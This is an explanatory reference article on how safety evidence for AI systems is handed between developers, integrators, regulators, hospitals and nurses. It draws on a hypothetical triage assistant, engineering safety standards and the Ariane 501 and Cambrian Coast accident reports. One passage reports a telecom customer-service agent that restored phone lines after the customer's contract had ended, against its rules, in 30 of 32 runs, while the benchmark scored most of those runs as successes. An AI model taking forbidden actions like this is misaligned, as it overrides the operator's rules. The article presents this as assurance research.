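# How assurance evidence survives handoffs between AI developers, deployers and operators

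## What assurance evidence is and who passes it to whom

Assurance evidence means the tests, analyses, reviews and records that people offer as reasons to believe a system is safe enough for a stated use. When a system contains an AI model, much of this evidence starts with the organisation that trained the model, which ran the early tests and knows how it made the model. A software company then builds the model into a product, a public authority decides whether the product may go on sale, an employer buys it, and the employer's staff work with it every day. Each of them receives part of the evidence and has to use it to make a decision.

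Writers on AI governance use different names for these parties. Here, the developer is the organisation that trains or builds the AI model or component (the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "provider"). The integrator builds someone else's component into a larger system. The deployer puts the finished system to use under its own authority, and the operator is the person who works with the system and has the job of noticing or correcting its failures. A regulator is a public body that approves or inspects systems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the integrator and "user" for the deployer. One organisation can hold two roles. For example, a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on data the company chooses) becomes a developer of the system it deploys, according to *Ensure Accountability Across the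 AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), part of a policy report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

Reed and colleagues write that developers know the limits and known failure modes of their models but not how customers will use them. Integrators adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs, though they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Deployers understand their own use best but may never hear of limits found earlier in the supply chain, so nobody sees the whole system. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) opens with the example of a customer-service chatbot, for which one organisation can supply the model, another host it and a third add safety filters and specialist knowledge. Evidence also changes hands within the developer before the model reaches a customer. *A Security-Oriented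 Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes data engineers passing their records to the team that builds the model, with no outside check that the records are complete.

### A hospital buys a triage assistant

In this invented example, a hospital buys an assistant to help its emergency department with triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. One company, the developer, trained the general-purpose language model that the assistant uses. A medical software firm, the integrator, wrote instructions that make the model assign one of five urgency levels, connected it to patients' records and rented servers to run it on. The assistant shows its suggestion only after a nurse has typed a note about the patient and entered an urgency level. The nurse can then raise the level, but the software prevents the nurse from lowering it.

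Hospitals already use AI for triage. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported that all eight of the institute's sites in North Carolina would get an AI voice agent for the nurse triage line. In a pilot, the agent had cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by almost two-thirds. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which nurses using an AI tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

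The software firm receives access to the model and some documents about it. One is a model card, a short document in which a developer states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. In this one, the developer advises against medical use without human review. Another is a system card, a longer report on a model, its safeguards and the decision to release it, which includes the model's scores on a set of health questions. The firm cannot see the training data or the tests that the developer ran but did not report. Even the published results may be hard to interpret, since research cited in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluation reports omit details needed to do so. From this material, the firm must decide whether the model is a sound base for triage and what to test for itself.

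Much then depends on the configuration, meaning the exact model version, instructions, tools, safeguards and hosting that somebody tested. The software firm uses the March version of the model with its own instructions, a link to patient records and no web search, which is not the configuration the developer tested. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, OpenAI reports running its main tests of safe answers without the system-level safeguards used in its products. OpenAI (2026) generally treated results for its earlier GPT-5.5 model as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computation per answer, and tested Pro separately only where it judged that the difference could matter. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning settings, which cover most use, and capabilities at the highest. The company discloses and explains all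 of these choices, but an integrator that ran the updated model at high reasoning effort for triage would find no safety score for that setting. Scores can also be wrong. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because of a misconfiguration in the earlier runs, so anyone who had copied the original figures had incorrect results.

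The integrator's additions can matter more than the model. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 16,107 adult walk-in visits to a German emergency department to compare the models' urgency levels with those nurses had assigned. Agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Only a set-up with structured, step-by-step instructions reached 0.75, and the instructions appeared to matter more than the model's design or size. A buyer therefore learns little from a model's triage score without knowing which instructions were used.

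The software firm then submits a safety case to the regulator. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. The firm claims that the assistant, used beside a nurse for adult walk-in patients, does not make seriously ill people wait longer. Its evidence is a test on past visits to two city hospitals, a short trial and the developer's system card. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also includes expert judgement, field data and explanations of a model's inner workings among the types of evidence for AI safety cases. The firm's argument connects its evidence to its claim by explaining why the assistant's errors do not lengthen waits. The assistant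 sometimes suggests too low a level, but the nurse has already entered one and cannot lower it, so a low suggestion cannot move anyone down the queue.

That argument needs a condition of use, something that must be true of the receiving system or its users for the supplier's safety claim to hold. In this case, the nurse must enter a level before the suggestion appears. The regulator cannot see whether this happens on the wards, and it knows the underlying model only through the firm's account. The firm had little information about the model to pass on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, and that developers of the most advanced models do not currently make one available.

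The regulator must decide whether the case holds up, and for which patients. The decision depends partly on who has the burden of proof, which is the duty to show that a claim is true and to bear the consequence if one cannot. Here the firm has that burden. It has no tests on children, so the regulator approves the assistant for adults only. If the regulator had the burden instead, the firm could sell the assistant for use with children until somebody showed that it was dangerous.

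The hospital, as deployer, receives the approval, a manual and a sales summary that reports 94% agreement with senior nurses. The safety case and the test logs stay with the firm. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* describes this as the usual position of a deployer, which is responsible for the running system but cannot see the upstream decisions behind it. The hospital must decide whether its own patients, staff and screens fit the conditions of use, and whether to test the assistant on its own past records before switching it on. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) give it good reason to run that test. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, they reviewed 27 studies and pooled four on adults in emergency departments. The AI tools gave a higher risk score to a patient who became critically ill or deteriorated than to one who did not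 about 87% of the time. But few researchers had checked their models at outside sites, and Ashour and El-Banna concluded that ranking patients well does not show that a tool improves outcomes or is ready for routine use.

At the end of the chain of suppliers, the nurse receives half an hour of training and a number on a screen. The nurse cannot see the tests, the safety case or the model card, and has a minute or two to decide how long a patient can wait, so it would help to know where the assistant tends to go wrong. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers paired patients of similar initial severity and asked three open-source models which one to prioritise. Adding to the record that a patient visited often, or had a history of psychiatric emergencies, made the models more likely to pass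 over the patient who later got worse. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that either detail flipped the choice in up to about 9.5% of comparisons. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three commercial models identical neurological symptoms and varied only the patient's age and gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 referred young men to the emergency room in 96.7% of trials, and young women of the same age in 6.7%. The gap disappeared at age 65. These experiments tested models on their own, and the effects differed between models, so a nurse needs to know how the particular configuration on the ward fails, and to be told of any new failures when it changes.

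Evidence also has to go back to the developer. The nurse is the first to see a bad suggestion, and the developer will not learn of it unless the hospital and the software firm report it. NTIA asks deployers to tell developers about refinements and actual impacts. The patient had no part in any of these decisions and is not included in the exchange, although some laws extend it to people in that position. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), for instance, describes information passing beyond the employer to the job applicant, who can ask for an explanation.

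### Five things that can go missing

Any of the following can drop out between one party and the next. The grouping is this reference's own.

- The conditions of use. The manual shows the nurse's entry coming first but nowhere explains that safety depends on it. To save time on night shifts, the hospital asks for a screen that shows the suggestion straight away, and lets the nurse accept it with one tap.
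- The identity of the tested configuration. The developer retires the March version and the software firm moves to its successor. The product keeps its name, and the hospital keeps the old test report.
- The unresolved doubts. An unresolved doubt is a known reason why a safety claim might be false that nobody has answered; safety engineers say "defeater". The firm's testers noticed low suggestions for frequent visitors and never found the cause. They left the matter in a log, because the order of the screens made it harmless.
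- The reasoning behind the conclusion. The hospital has the approval and the 94%, but not the argument about who enters a level first. Nobody there can tell that the new night screen undoes it.
- The operator's knowledge of how the system fails. The nurse has no reason to distrust a low suggestion for a frequent visitor, or to suspect that the same note entered twice may bring two different levels. Benning and colleagues found substantial variation on repetition in 23% of cases.

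Either loss alone might do no harm. The testers were right that low suggestions did not matter while the nurse's entry came first, and the night screen would matter less if the nurse knew which suggestions to doubt. When both losses occur, a frequent visitor with a serious illness can be left in the waiting room because the nurse accepted a low suggestion at night.

### Four ways evidence can fail the receiver

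Some evidence never existed. For example, nobody tested the assistant on children, so there are no results to request. In other cases the developer could hardly have produced the evidence. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting. Reed and colleagues likewise describe risks that come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and stay hidden until the customer starts using the combined system.

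Other evidence, such as the log entry about frequent visitors, was never passed on. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason for this kind of omission. The firm in the example had a more innocent reason, because its testers believed the problem was solved.

Evidence can also reach the receiver and go unused. The manual limits the assistant to adults, but it is kept in the purchasing office, and a nurse on the ward uses the assistant for a nine-year-old. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. Barrett and colleagues argue that this danger is growing. A good safety case used to be sufficient proof that its writers understood the system, but they think it may no longer be when writers are under time pressure and AI produces some of the documents.

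Finally, evidence can be accurate and carefully read but no longer apply. The head nurse studies a test report in which every figure is correct, but the report covers the March version and the ward is now running its successor.

Each cause needs a different remedy. Missing evidence requires new tests, withheld evidence requires disclosure, an unopened manual requires training or an on-screen warning, and an outdated report requires a retest whenever the configuration changes. But staff on the ward cannot easily tell these causes apart. A nurse who finds no figures for children cannot know whether the firm never ran the test or ran it and withheld the result, and an auditor who works only from published documents has much the same problem.

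## How a safety claim about a component can hold in someone else's system

Makers of brakes, valves and railway signals have supplied parts for other companies' systems for decades, and engineers in those industries have worked out how to send safety evidence with the part. The supplier claims that the component has a certain safety property if the system around it meets certain conditions. Once the buyer has checked that its system meets those conditions, it can rely on the property.

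### Contracts and conditions

Software engineers call a claim of this form a contract and write it as C = ⟨A, G⟩, where A is the set of assumptions about the component's surroundings and G is the set of guarantees the component offers when those assumptions are true. The supplier first shows that G follows from A, which it can do without knowing the customer. The integrator then shows that A is true in its own system, which engineers call discharging the assumptions. If both steps succeed, G holds in that system.

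The division of work depends on who controls what. In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues let a contract make assumptions only about things outside the component. In the triage example, the rule that a nurse cannot lower a level is part of the software, so the software firm can test it. The hospital chooses the night screen, so the firm can only assume that nurses enter a level first. If the hospital switches to the one-tap screen, that assumption becomes false and the contract no longer supports any conclusion. The assistant might still be safe with that screen, but someone would need new evidence to show it.

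Šljivo and colleagues also distinguish strong contracts, whose assumptions must be true wherever anyone uses the component, from weak contracts, which describe how the component behaves in some of those places. They tried the method on software that two different construction machines use to move a lifting arm to a preset position. Limits on the permitted settings would go in a strong contract, and positioning accuracy would go in a weak one because it could depend on the machine's physical properties. They accept that nobody can reasonably put every safety-relevant fact into formal logic, so a person still has to read and judge some assumptions written in ordinary sentences.

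One component's guarantee can satisfy another's assumption. If a hosting company guarantees that it will keep running the March version of the model, the software firm can use that guarantee to support its assumption about which version is running. This reasoning fails when it is circular. Suppose the hospital relies on the assistant to catch nurses' mistakes, while the software firm relies on nurses to catch the assistant's mistakes. Each party justifies its assumption by pointing to the other, and neither has evidence that the assistant or the nurses actually catch these mistakes.

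### Safety cases in modules

Engineers can also divide a safety case into modules, with each company writing the modules for its own components. Goal Structuring Notation, a method of drawing safety arguments as diagrams, shows each claim as a "goal" and connects it to smaller claims, evidence and context. It has a symbol, the "away goal", for a claim that one module uses and another supports. The triage firm could write "the model keeps to the five urgency levels" as an away goal and refer the regulator to the developer's module. The firm would not have to repeat the developer's tests, but it would have to check that the developer had tested with instructions and notes similar to its own.

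A failure that is dangerous in one system can be harmless in another, so a ready-made module may include material irrelevant to the receiving system. Šljivo and colleagues therefore store contracts together with their evidence, and generate a new argument for each system from the contracts that apply there. Their method works only if both the component and the receiving system already have contracts, so someone would have to write one for a hospital ward before using the method there.

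### Cars: the safety element out of context

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has rules for parts that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle they will go into. The standard calls such a part a safety element out of context. Microcontrollers and communication software are typical examples. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association, explains how to use such software.

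The supplier guesses which safety requirements a future vehicle will place on the part and develops the part to meet them. It also lists "assumptions of use", the conditions that the buyer must meet. The supplier puts both lists in a safety manual and writes a safety case to show that the part meets the assumed requirements. The carmaker, or whichever company integrates the part, works out its vehicle's safety requirements from the vehicle's hazards. It compares these requirements with the ones the supplier assumed and checks that it meets the assumptions of use. If either check fails, the integrator must add safety measures or choose another part. The integrator is also responsible for any safety requirement that the part does not cover.

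In ZVEI's worked example of a steering-column lock, a safety analysis led to a new requirement that the software may set the vehicle's speed to zero only if it has received a valid speed signal. A supplier selling that software separately would depend on the rest of the car for a trustworthy signal, and would have to list this as an assumption of use.

ZVEI warns that buyers can easily overlook the work of integration. Buyers also have to show that functions they do not need stay switched off, for example by monitoring which parts of the program run. A general-purpose language model is an extreme case, since triage uses a tiny part of what the model can do. Šljivo and colleagues criticise the standard for setting out what information the integrator needs without giving guidance on how to record the assumptions systematically and check them.

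### Industrial equipment: the safety manual

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down industrial plant. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains why the standard requires a safety manual with every compliant component. To use a component safely, an integrator needs to know how it fails, what safety function it will serve, what conditions it will work in, and what facilities exist for testing and maintaining it. The manufacturer typically knows only how the component fails. The integrator knows the rest but knows little about the component's design.

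A hardware manual lists the ways the component can fail, how often the manufacturer expects each failure, and what maintenance the figures depend on. The manufacturer must also justify its claims. It cannot classify a failure as safe or dangerous until it knows the application. For example, a temperature sensor that reads too high will shut down a boiler unnecessarily, which is a nuisance. In a frost-protection system, the same fault leaves the heating off and the pipes freeze. Software manuals mainly cover the assumptions behind the design, the interfaces, the environment the program needs, and the safe state it returns to after certain failures. The last of the 22 items on the association's checklist is instructions for reporting failures to the manufacturer.

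Many suppliers also offer a certificate, which IEC 61508 does not require. According to the association, a component that has a certificate but no safety manual does not comply with the standard. The figures on a certificate may describe the best case, and some configurations of a certified product may not reach any of the standard's safety levels. The hospital in the triage example has an approval and a sales summary, which is close to having a certificate without a safety manual.

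The draft of the next edition's software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the annex on safety manuals, including its section on justifying claims. The draft of the first part adds a clarification about artificial intelligence to the scope.

### Railways: three levels of safety case

*EN 50129:2003*, the European standard for electronic railway signalling, separates claims that hold for a product wherever it is used from claims that hold only in one installation. Its scope distinguishes equipment that is independent of any application, equipment for a class of applications, and systems for one specific application. Each level can have its own safety case. The examples below are invented.

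| Level | Railway example | Nearest equivalent in the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic product | A sensor that counts axles | The language model |
| Generic application | Automatic level crossings that use the sensor | Triage of adult walk-in patients beside a nurse |
| Specific application | The crossing on one named road | One hospital's emergency department, with its own staff and screens |

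How widely an approval can be accepted depends on its level. Under the current edition, BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), railways in different countries can accept each other's approvals of generic products and generic applications. This cross-acceptance does not extend to "any single specific application". The *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case* from CRR, Ireland's rail regulator, applies a similar rule. An applicant may refer to the generic safety cases to avoid repeating work, but only a case for the specific application can support acceptance. Every chapter of that case must set out its constraints, dependencies, assumptions and caveats.

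The conditions attached to a safety case are called "safety-related application conditions". CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) includes an example template for recording them and a separate clause on how one safety case depends on another. In the triage example, the software firm has written a safety case for the generic application, but the developer has not supplied one for the model and nobody has written one for the hospital.

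### Three calculations with test results

Integrators also need to know what a supplier's test results allow them to conclude. Three short calculations cover the most common mistakes.

Suppose the triage firm runs 3,000 test cases and finds no dangerous errors. If the cases are independent and the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.001. If the true rate were above 1 in 1,000, there would be less than a 5% chance of finding no errors. Statisticians therefore call 1 in 1,000 the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of this bound.

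The bound is too low if the tests are not independent. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, analysed 456 recorded runs of an AI agent that handled customers' problems for a telecom company. The agent never broke the rule against making more than one call per message. Treating all 456 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.66% on the rate of violations. But the agent had attempted 114 tasks four times each, and treating only the tasks as independent raises the bound to 2.6%. By the same reasoning, if the triage firm's 3,000 tests were 750 patient notes run four times each, its bound would be about 1 in 250.

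The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 cases involved frequent visitors to the emergency department, finding no errors would rule out only error rates above about 9.5% for those patients.

The second calculation changes the mix of easy and hard cases. Suppose the assistant makes errors on 1% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones. At a hospital where 90% of cases are easy, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. At a hospital where only 40% are easy, it is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%, more than three times as high with the same software.

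The second hospital could have predicted this if the firm had given it separate figures for easy and hard cases. The overall figure of 1.9% is much less useful, even if the hospital knows that 10% of the test cases were hard. The second hospital's error rate could be anywhere from about 0.8%, if all the test errors were on easy cases, to 11.4%, if they were all on hard ones. Even separate figures help only if "hard" means the same thing in both places. A hard case at a city hospital may be a patient with several illnesses, while at a rural one it may be a farm injury that the firm never tested.

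Suppose the firm's safety claim depends on four conditions at the hospital: nurses enter a level first, they use the assistant only for adults, the servers run the tested version, and patients' notes have the tested format. The hospital is 95% confident of each. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95^4, or about 81%.

The four conditions may well not be independent, since one short-staffed night could break several at once. Joint confidence is lowest if no two conditions ever fail together, because the four 5% chances of failure then add up to 20%. The hospital can therefore be at least 80% confident that all four hold, however they are related. Huang proves a similar rule for statistical bounds on a single deployment, in which the limits on the error rates add up, and so do the chances that those limits are wrong.

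With ten conditions at 95% each, the guaranteed minimum confidence that all of them hold falls to 50%. To be at least 95% confident that all four conditions hold, without assuming independence, the hospital would need 98.75% confidence in each. If a condition fails, the firm's claim loses its support, though a patient is not necessarily harmed.

### Why learned components strain the scheme

A supplier can state a guarantee precisely only if it can specify what the component should do. In 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* already recommended different safety requirements for functions that engineers can specify and functions that they cannot. It also recommended allowing machine learning only in individual components, because most techniques for system safety do not work when one learned model runs the whole system. It pointed out that machine learning can create hazards even when no part malfunctions.

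Triage is hard to specify in this way because nobody can write down the right urgency level for every possible note, so the software firm measures the assistant's agreement with senior nurses instead. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes the general problem that developers often judge an AI system against people or older systems that nobody formally certified. An assistant that copied the senior nurses' mistakes would score perfectly on this measure.

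An IEC 61508 hardware manual needs a list of failure modes, and such a list is also difficult to complete for an AI model. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, and *A Structured Approach* notes that some unexpected behaviour emerges only under conditions like real use.

Aircraft software stays the same after certification, but a developer may update a language model without telling the companies that build on it, leaving their test results out of date.

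Configuration also matters for ordinary industrial equipment, but the manufacturer can list the combinations that work. A language model's developer cannot, because integrators write instructions in ordinary language and can word them in endless ways. In Benning and colleagues' triage tests, the instructions appeared to matter more than the model, so a developer that wanted to guarantee triage quality would have to make assumptions about instructions its customers had not yet written.

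Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, describes verified components that fail to form a trustworthy system because their assumptions are incompatible. Suppose the maker of a safety monitor assumes that stopping a robot is always safe. The monitor works well on a wheeled robot, but on a two-legged robot carrying a load, an immediate stop may cause an accident.

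*A Structured Approach* acknowledges that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual changes in use. With AI, the main difference is that much of the uncertainty appears after the system is built. Suppliers can still make conditional claims if they keep them narrow. The triage firm, for example, can prove that the software around the model rejects any answer outside the five levels. That guarantee would survive a change of model, as long as every answer still passed through the check. Whether the model chooses the right level is more important, but the firm cannot prove that it always does and must rely on tests that do not carry over as easily.

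### Proposals from 2026

Researchers have proposed ways to make safety arguments easier to reuse and ways to stop people from reusing evidence where it does not apply. They support these proposals mainly with worked examples and analysis of existing data.

*A Structured Approach* offers reusable templates and patterns for safety cases, based on a review of 112 studies. The four patterns address recurring problems, such as justifying a model after an update or assessing risk when there is no agreed right answer. A company fills in the claims, arguments and evidence for its own system. The paper illustrates the method with a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders.

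A template saves a company from inventing the structure of an argument, but the company still has to find its own evidence and check its own conditions. One case study also cannot show whether templates help people notice mistakes. They could make mistakes harder to notice, since a ready-made form makes it easier to produce the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues warn about.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which is closer to the older engineering theory, describes AI agents made of modules with mathematically proved guarantees. Once someone has checked how several modules work together, the combination offers guarantees in the same form as a single module and can become part of a larger system. An assurance case connects the proofs to the conditions they need and the people responsible for them. If a payment provider changes its access policy, for instance, a reader can trace that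 condition to every contract whose proof uses it.

The approach is strongest where engineers can define the commitment exactly, as with a spending limit. It would be much harder to apply to the triage assistant's judgement about how long a patient can wait. Someone also has to check requirements for every tool that a module can use, and a proof doesn't protect against a condition that nobody wrote down.

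Other proposals tie evidence to one deployment. Huang defines a deployment as a particular combination of model, instructions, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, and counts a change to the model, instructions or tools as a new deployment. In the telecom data, the agent was not supposed to restore a phone line after seeing that its contract had ended. It broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where the situation arose, although the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes. Huang then considers adding a gate, which is software that blocks the forbidden action. The gate guarantees that the agent will obey this rule, provided that every relevant action passes through the gate and the gate has the right records.

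The guarantee applies only to the system with the gate, but the results for the other 19 rules apply only to the system without it, because nobody has observed what the agent does after the gate refuses an action. So adding a safeguard can leave a company without evidence for its other claims. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) is similarly strict in its design for controlling AI agents. It ties each result to a named version of the software and does not count a benchmark on one version as evidence for another.

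The obvious objection is the amount of testing required. To support a bound of 1 in 1,000 after every monthly update, the triage firm would need 36,000 clean tests a year. Many of these would be redundant, since a small update may leave most behaviour unchanged. Huang allows evidence from one deployment to be used in another if someone argues that it transfers, but does not explain what would make that argument good. The evaluation also covers only one set of telecom tasks and one interpretation of the company's rules.

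*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a less strict approach. Each piece of evidence carries a record of the tested configuration, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. A change cancels only the evidence that depends on the changed part. For example, when the hospital introduces its night screen, the evidence about nurses entering a level first would lapse, but the evidence of the model's accuracy on past notes would still stand.

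Srivastava also separates the expected loss from a failure into three factors: the probability of the failure, the probability that it then causes harm, and the average severity of that harm. This helps to explain why a developer's tests cannot determine the risk at a hospital. Suppose the assistant gives a dangerously low suggestion in 2% of cases. With the original screen, 1 in 200 of those suggestions harms a patient, so the overall risk is 1 in 10,000. With the night screen, 1 in 10 does, and the risk rises to 1 in 500. In this invented example, the hospital could make the assistant 20 times more likely to harm a patient without changing the model.

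Srivastava states that no part of the proposal has been tested in practice, and illustrates it with an invented agent that handles refunds. The proposal's biggest weakness is that somebody has to list the dependencies correctly in advance, which may be impossible with a learned model. If the triage firm did not realise that the assistant's accuracy depended on the layout of patients' notes, it would leave the layout off the list. The hospital could then introduce a new form, and the old test results would still appear valid.

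## Accident reports: evidence reused in a new system

A list of dependencies is little use if it omits the one that matters, and two official investigations describe in detail how this happened with conventional software. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up because its guidance software contained an assumption that was true only of Ariane 4. In 2017 trains in Wales ran without their temporary speed limits because of a fault in a signalling system whose safety argument relied on an unfinished French project. The investigators could read internal documents and reproduce the failures, so they could explain much more than an outsider normally can.

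### Ariane 501

Ariane 5 made its first flight, Flight 501, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at a height of around 3,700 metres, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES set up an inquiry board, and its chairman presented the findings about six weeks later in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996).

Ariane 5 steered using an inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that works out how the rocket is moving and which way it points. It carried two of these units, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

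Part of the software aligned the unit before launch. Alignment assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results mean nothing after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running into the flight, until 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. This meant that if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that they did not want to change software that worked.

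While it ran, the alignment software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which is related to the rocket's horizontal speed. The program converted this number from a 64-bit format, which can store very large values, to a 16-bit signed integer, whose maximum is 32,767. A larger value causes an error. Programmers can protect a conversion by specifying what the program should do with a value that does not fit, but this adds to the workload of the unit's computer, which the project had limited to 80%, so the engineers did not protect every conversion. They identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

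This was correct for Ariane 4, whose horizontal bias cannot reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 follows a different path, and its horizontal speed builds up five times as fast. Suppose the bias on Ariane 4 peaked at 8,000, an invented figure that is about a quarter of the limit. If the bias rises in proportion to horizontal speed, it would reach 40,000 on Ariane 5, which is above the limit. In contract terms, the unit's guarantee of good guidance data depended on an assumption about the trajectory that was false for Ariane 5.

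The conversion failed about 37 seconds after the command to ignite the main engine, when the alignment function had about ten seconds left to run. It failed first in the standby unit and a fraction of a second later in the active one. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind. Shutting down makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit is probably still working, but both units had the same design error. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket.

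### Why the reviews and tests missed it

Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed which variables to leave unprotected, but the board found no reference to the justification in the source code. Among so many documents, the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". The unit's specification also did not list the restrictions on use that followed from the decision. The board thought such a list should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, and that it would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. The safety manual for a car component has the same purpose.

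The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The supplier rigorously tested the unit under environmental conditions beyond those expected for Ariane 5, but nobody tested it with an Ariane 5 countdown and flight path. Engineers could have run that test on the ground with a turntable and simulated accelerometer signals.

Another opportunity came when engineers simulated complete flights with much of the real equipment connected. They had planned to include the inertial units, but in 1992 decided to use software models instead. They argued that the units had already qualified as equipment, that the test signals would not be precise enough, and that only a model could simulate failures. The simulator also ran in 6-millisecond steps, while the unit ran in 1-millisecond steps. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but saw a "definite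 risk" in treating the units as proven by their own qualification or by their use on Ariane 4. The people running the system tests relied on the equipment tests, which did not cover the new trajectory because the specification did not include it.

After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the real flight path and reproduced the failure. The board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and giving justification documents the same attention as code. It wanted engineers to find every implicit assumption in the flight software and check it against the restrictions on the equipment. It also asked for outside reviewers who would examine the substance of an argument, not just confirm that somebody had done the checks.

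In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised to act on all the recommendations. It also promised to improve the flow of information between equipment teams and system engineers. Equipment teams would explain how their units behave normally and when they fail, and system engineers would explain how the rocket would use the units.

### The Cambrian Coast line

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and along the Welsh coast to Pwllheli. Since 2011 they have used a signalling system without lineside signals. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed, which appear on a screen in the driver's cab. Network Rail owns the lines. Ansaldo STS, now part of Hitachi, supplied the system, and Lloyd's Register Rail was the independent safety assessor.

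Signallers enter temporary speed limits through a separate sub-system called GEST, which passes them to the radio block centre. In October 2017 there were seven of these limits, all meant to give people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train.

Just after 11 p.m. on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year when it met a situation its programmers had not foreseen. The restart erased the temporary speed limits from its memory. GEST should have sent them again but did not, although its screen showed them all as loaded. The next morning, three trains ran over the line and none of their drivers reported a problem. The fourth train went through a 30 km/h limit north of Barmouth at about 80 km/h. No accident resulted, and its driver then reported a fault with the information on the cab display.

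*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains why the screen was wrong. The GEST server ran several small programs, known as threads. One exchanged data with the radio block centre and another with the signallers' terminal. A third, the Operation thread, carried information between those two threads. When it stopped, probably because of a corrupted database entry, the other two kept running with old data. The alarms monitored only the external connections, which were still working. The same fault had stopped the limits from loading and kept the screen from showing that they were missing.

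### How the condition of use disappeared

European requirements called for the system to enforce speed limits at safety integrity level 4, the highest of four, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure per billion hours. Ansaldo had designed GEST to level 2. To make up the difference, its designers relied on the signallers, who had to compare the screen with a printed list of limits after each restart before letting trains run.

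This check works only if the screen can still be accurate when the limits fail to load. Suppose GEST fails to load the limits after 1 restart in 1,000, and a signaller looking at an accurate screen overlooks the problem 1 time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, trains run without limits after 1 restart in a million. If the fault that stops the loading also freezes the screen, the signaller can't see the problem, and trains run without limits after 1 restart in 1,000. The nurse in the triage example provides a similar check, which the one-tap night screen would undermine in a similar way.

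RAIB thought the Spanish team that wrote the program probably did not know that the information on the screen had to travel by a different route from the limits being loaded. The system requirements, which Ansaldo had translated from French, called for the terminal to show the actual status of the limits at all times. Engineers in France turned these into software requirements for their colleagues in Spain, but left out one item, about updating the display continuously from the radio block centre. Neither document stated that the display needed a separate data path.

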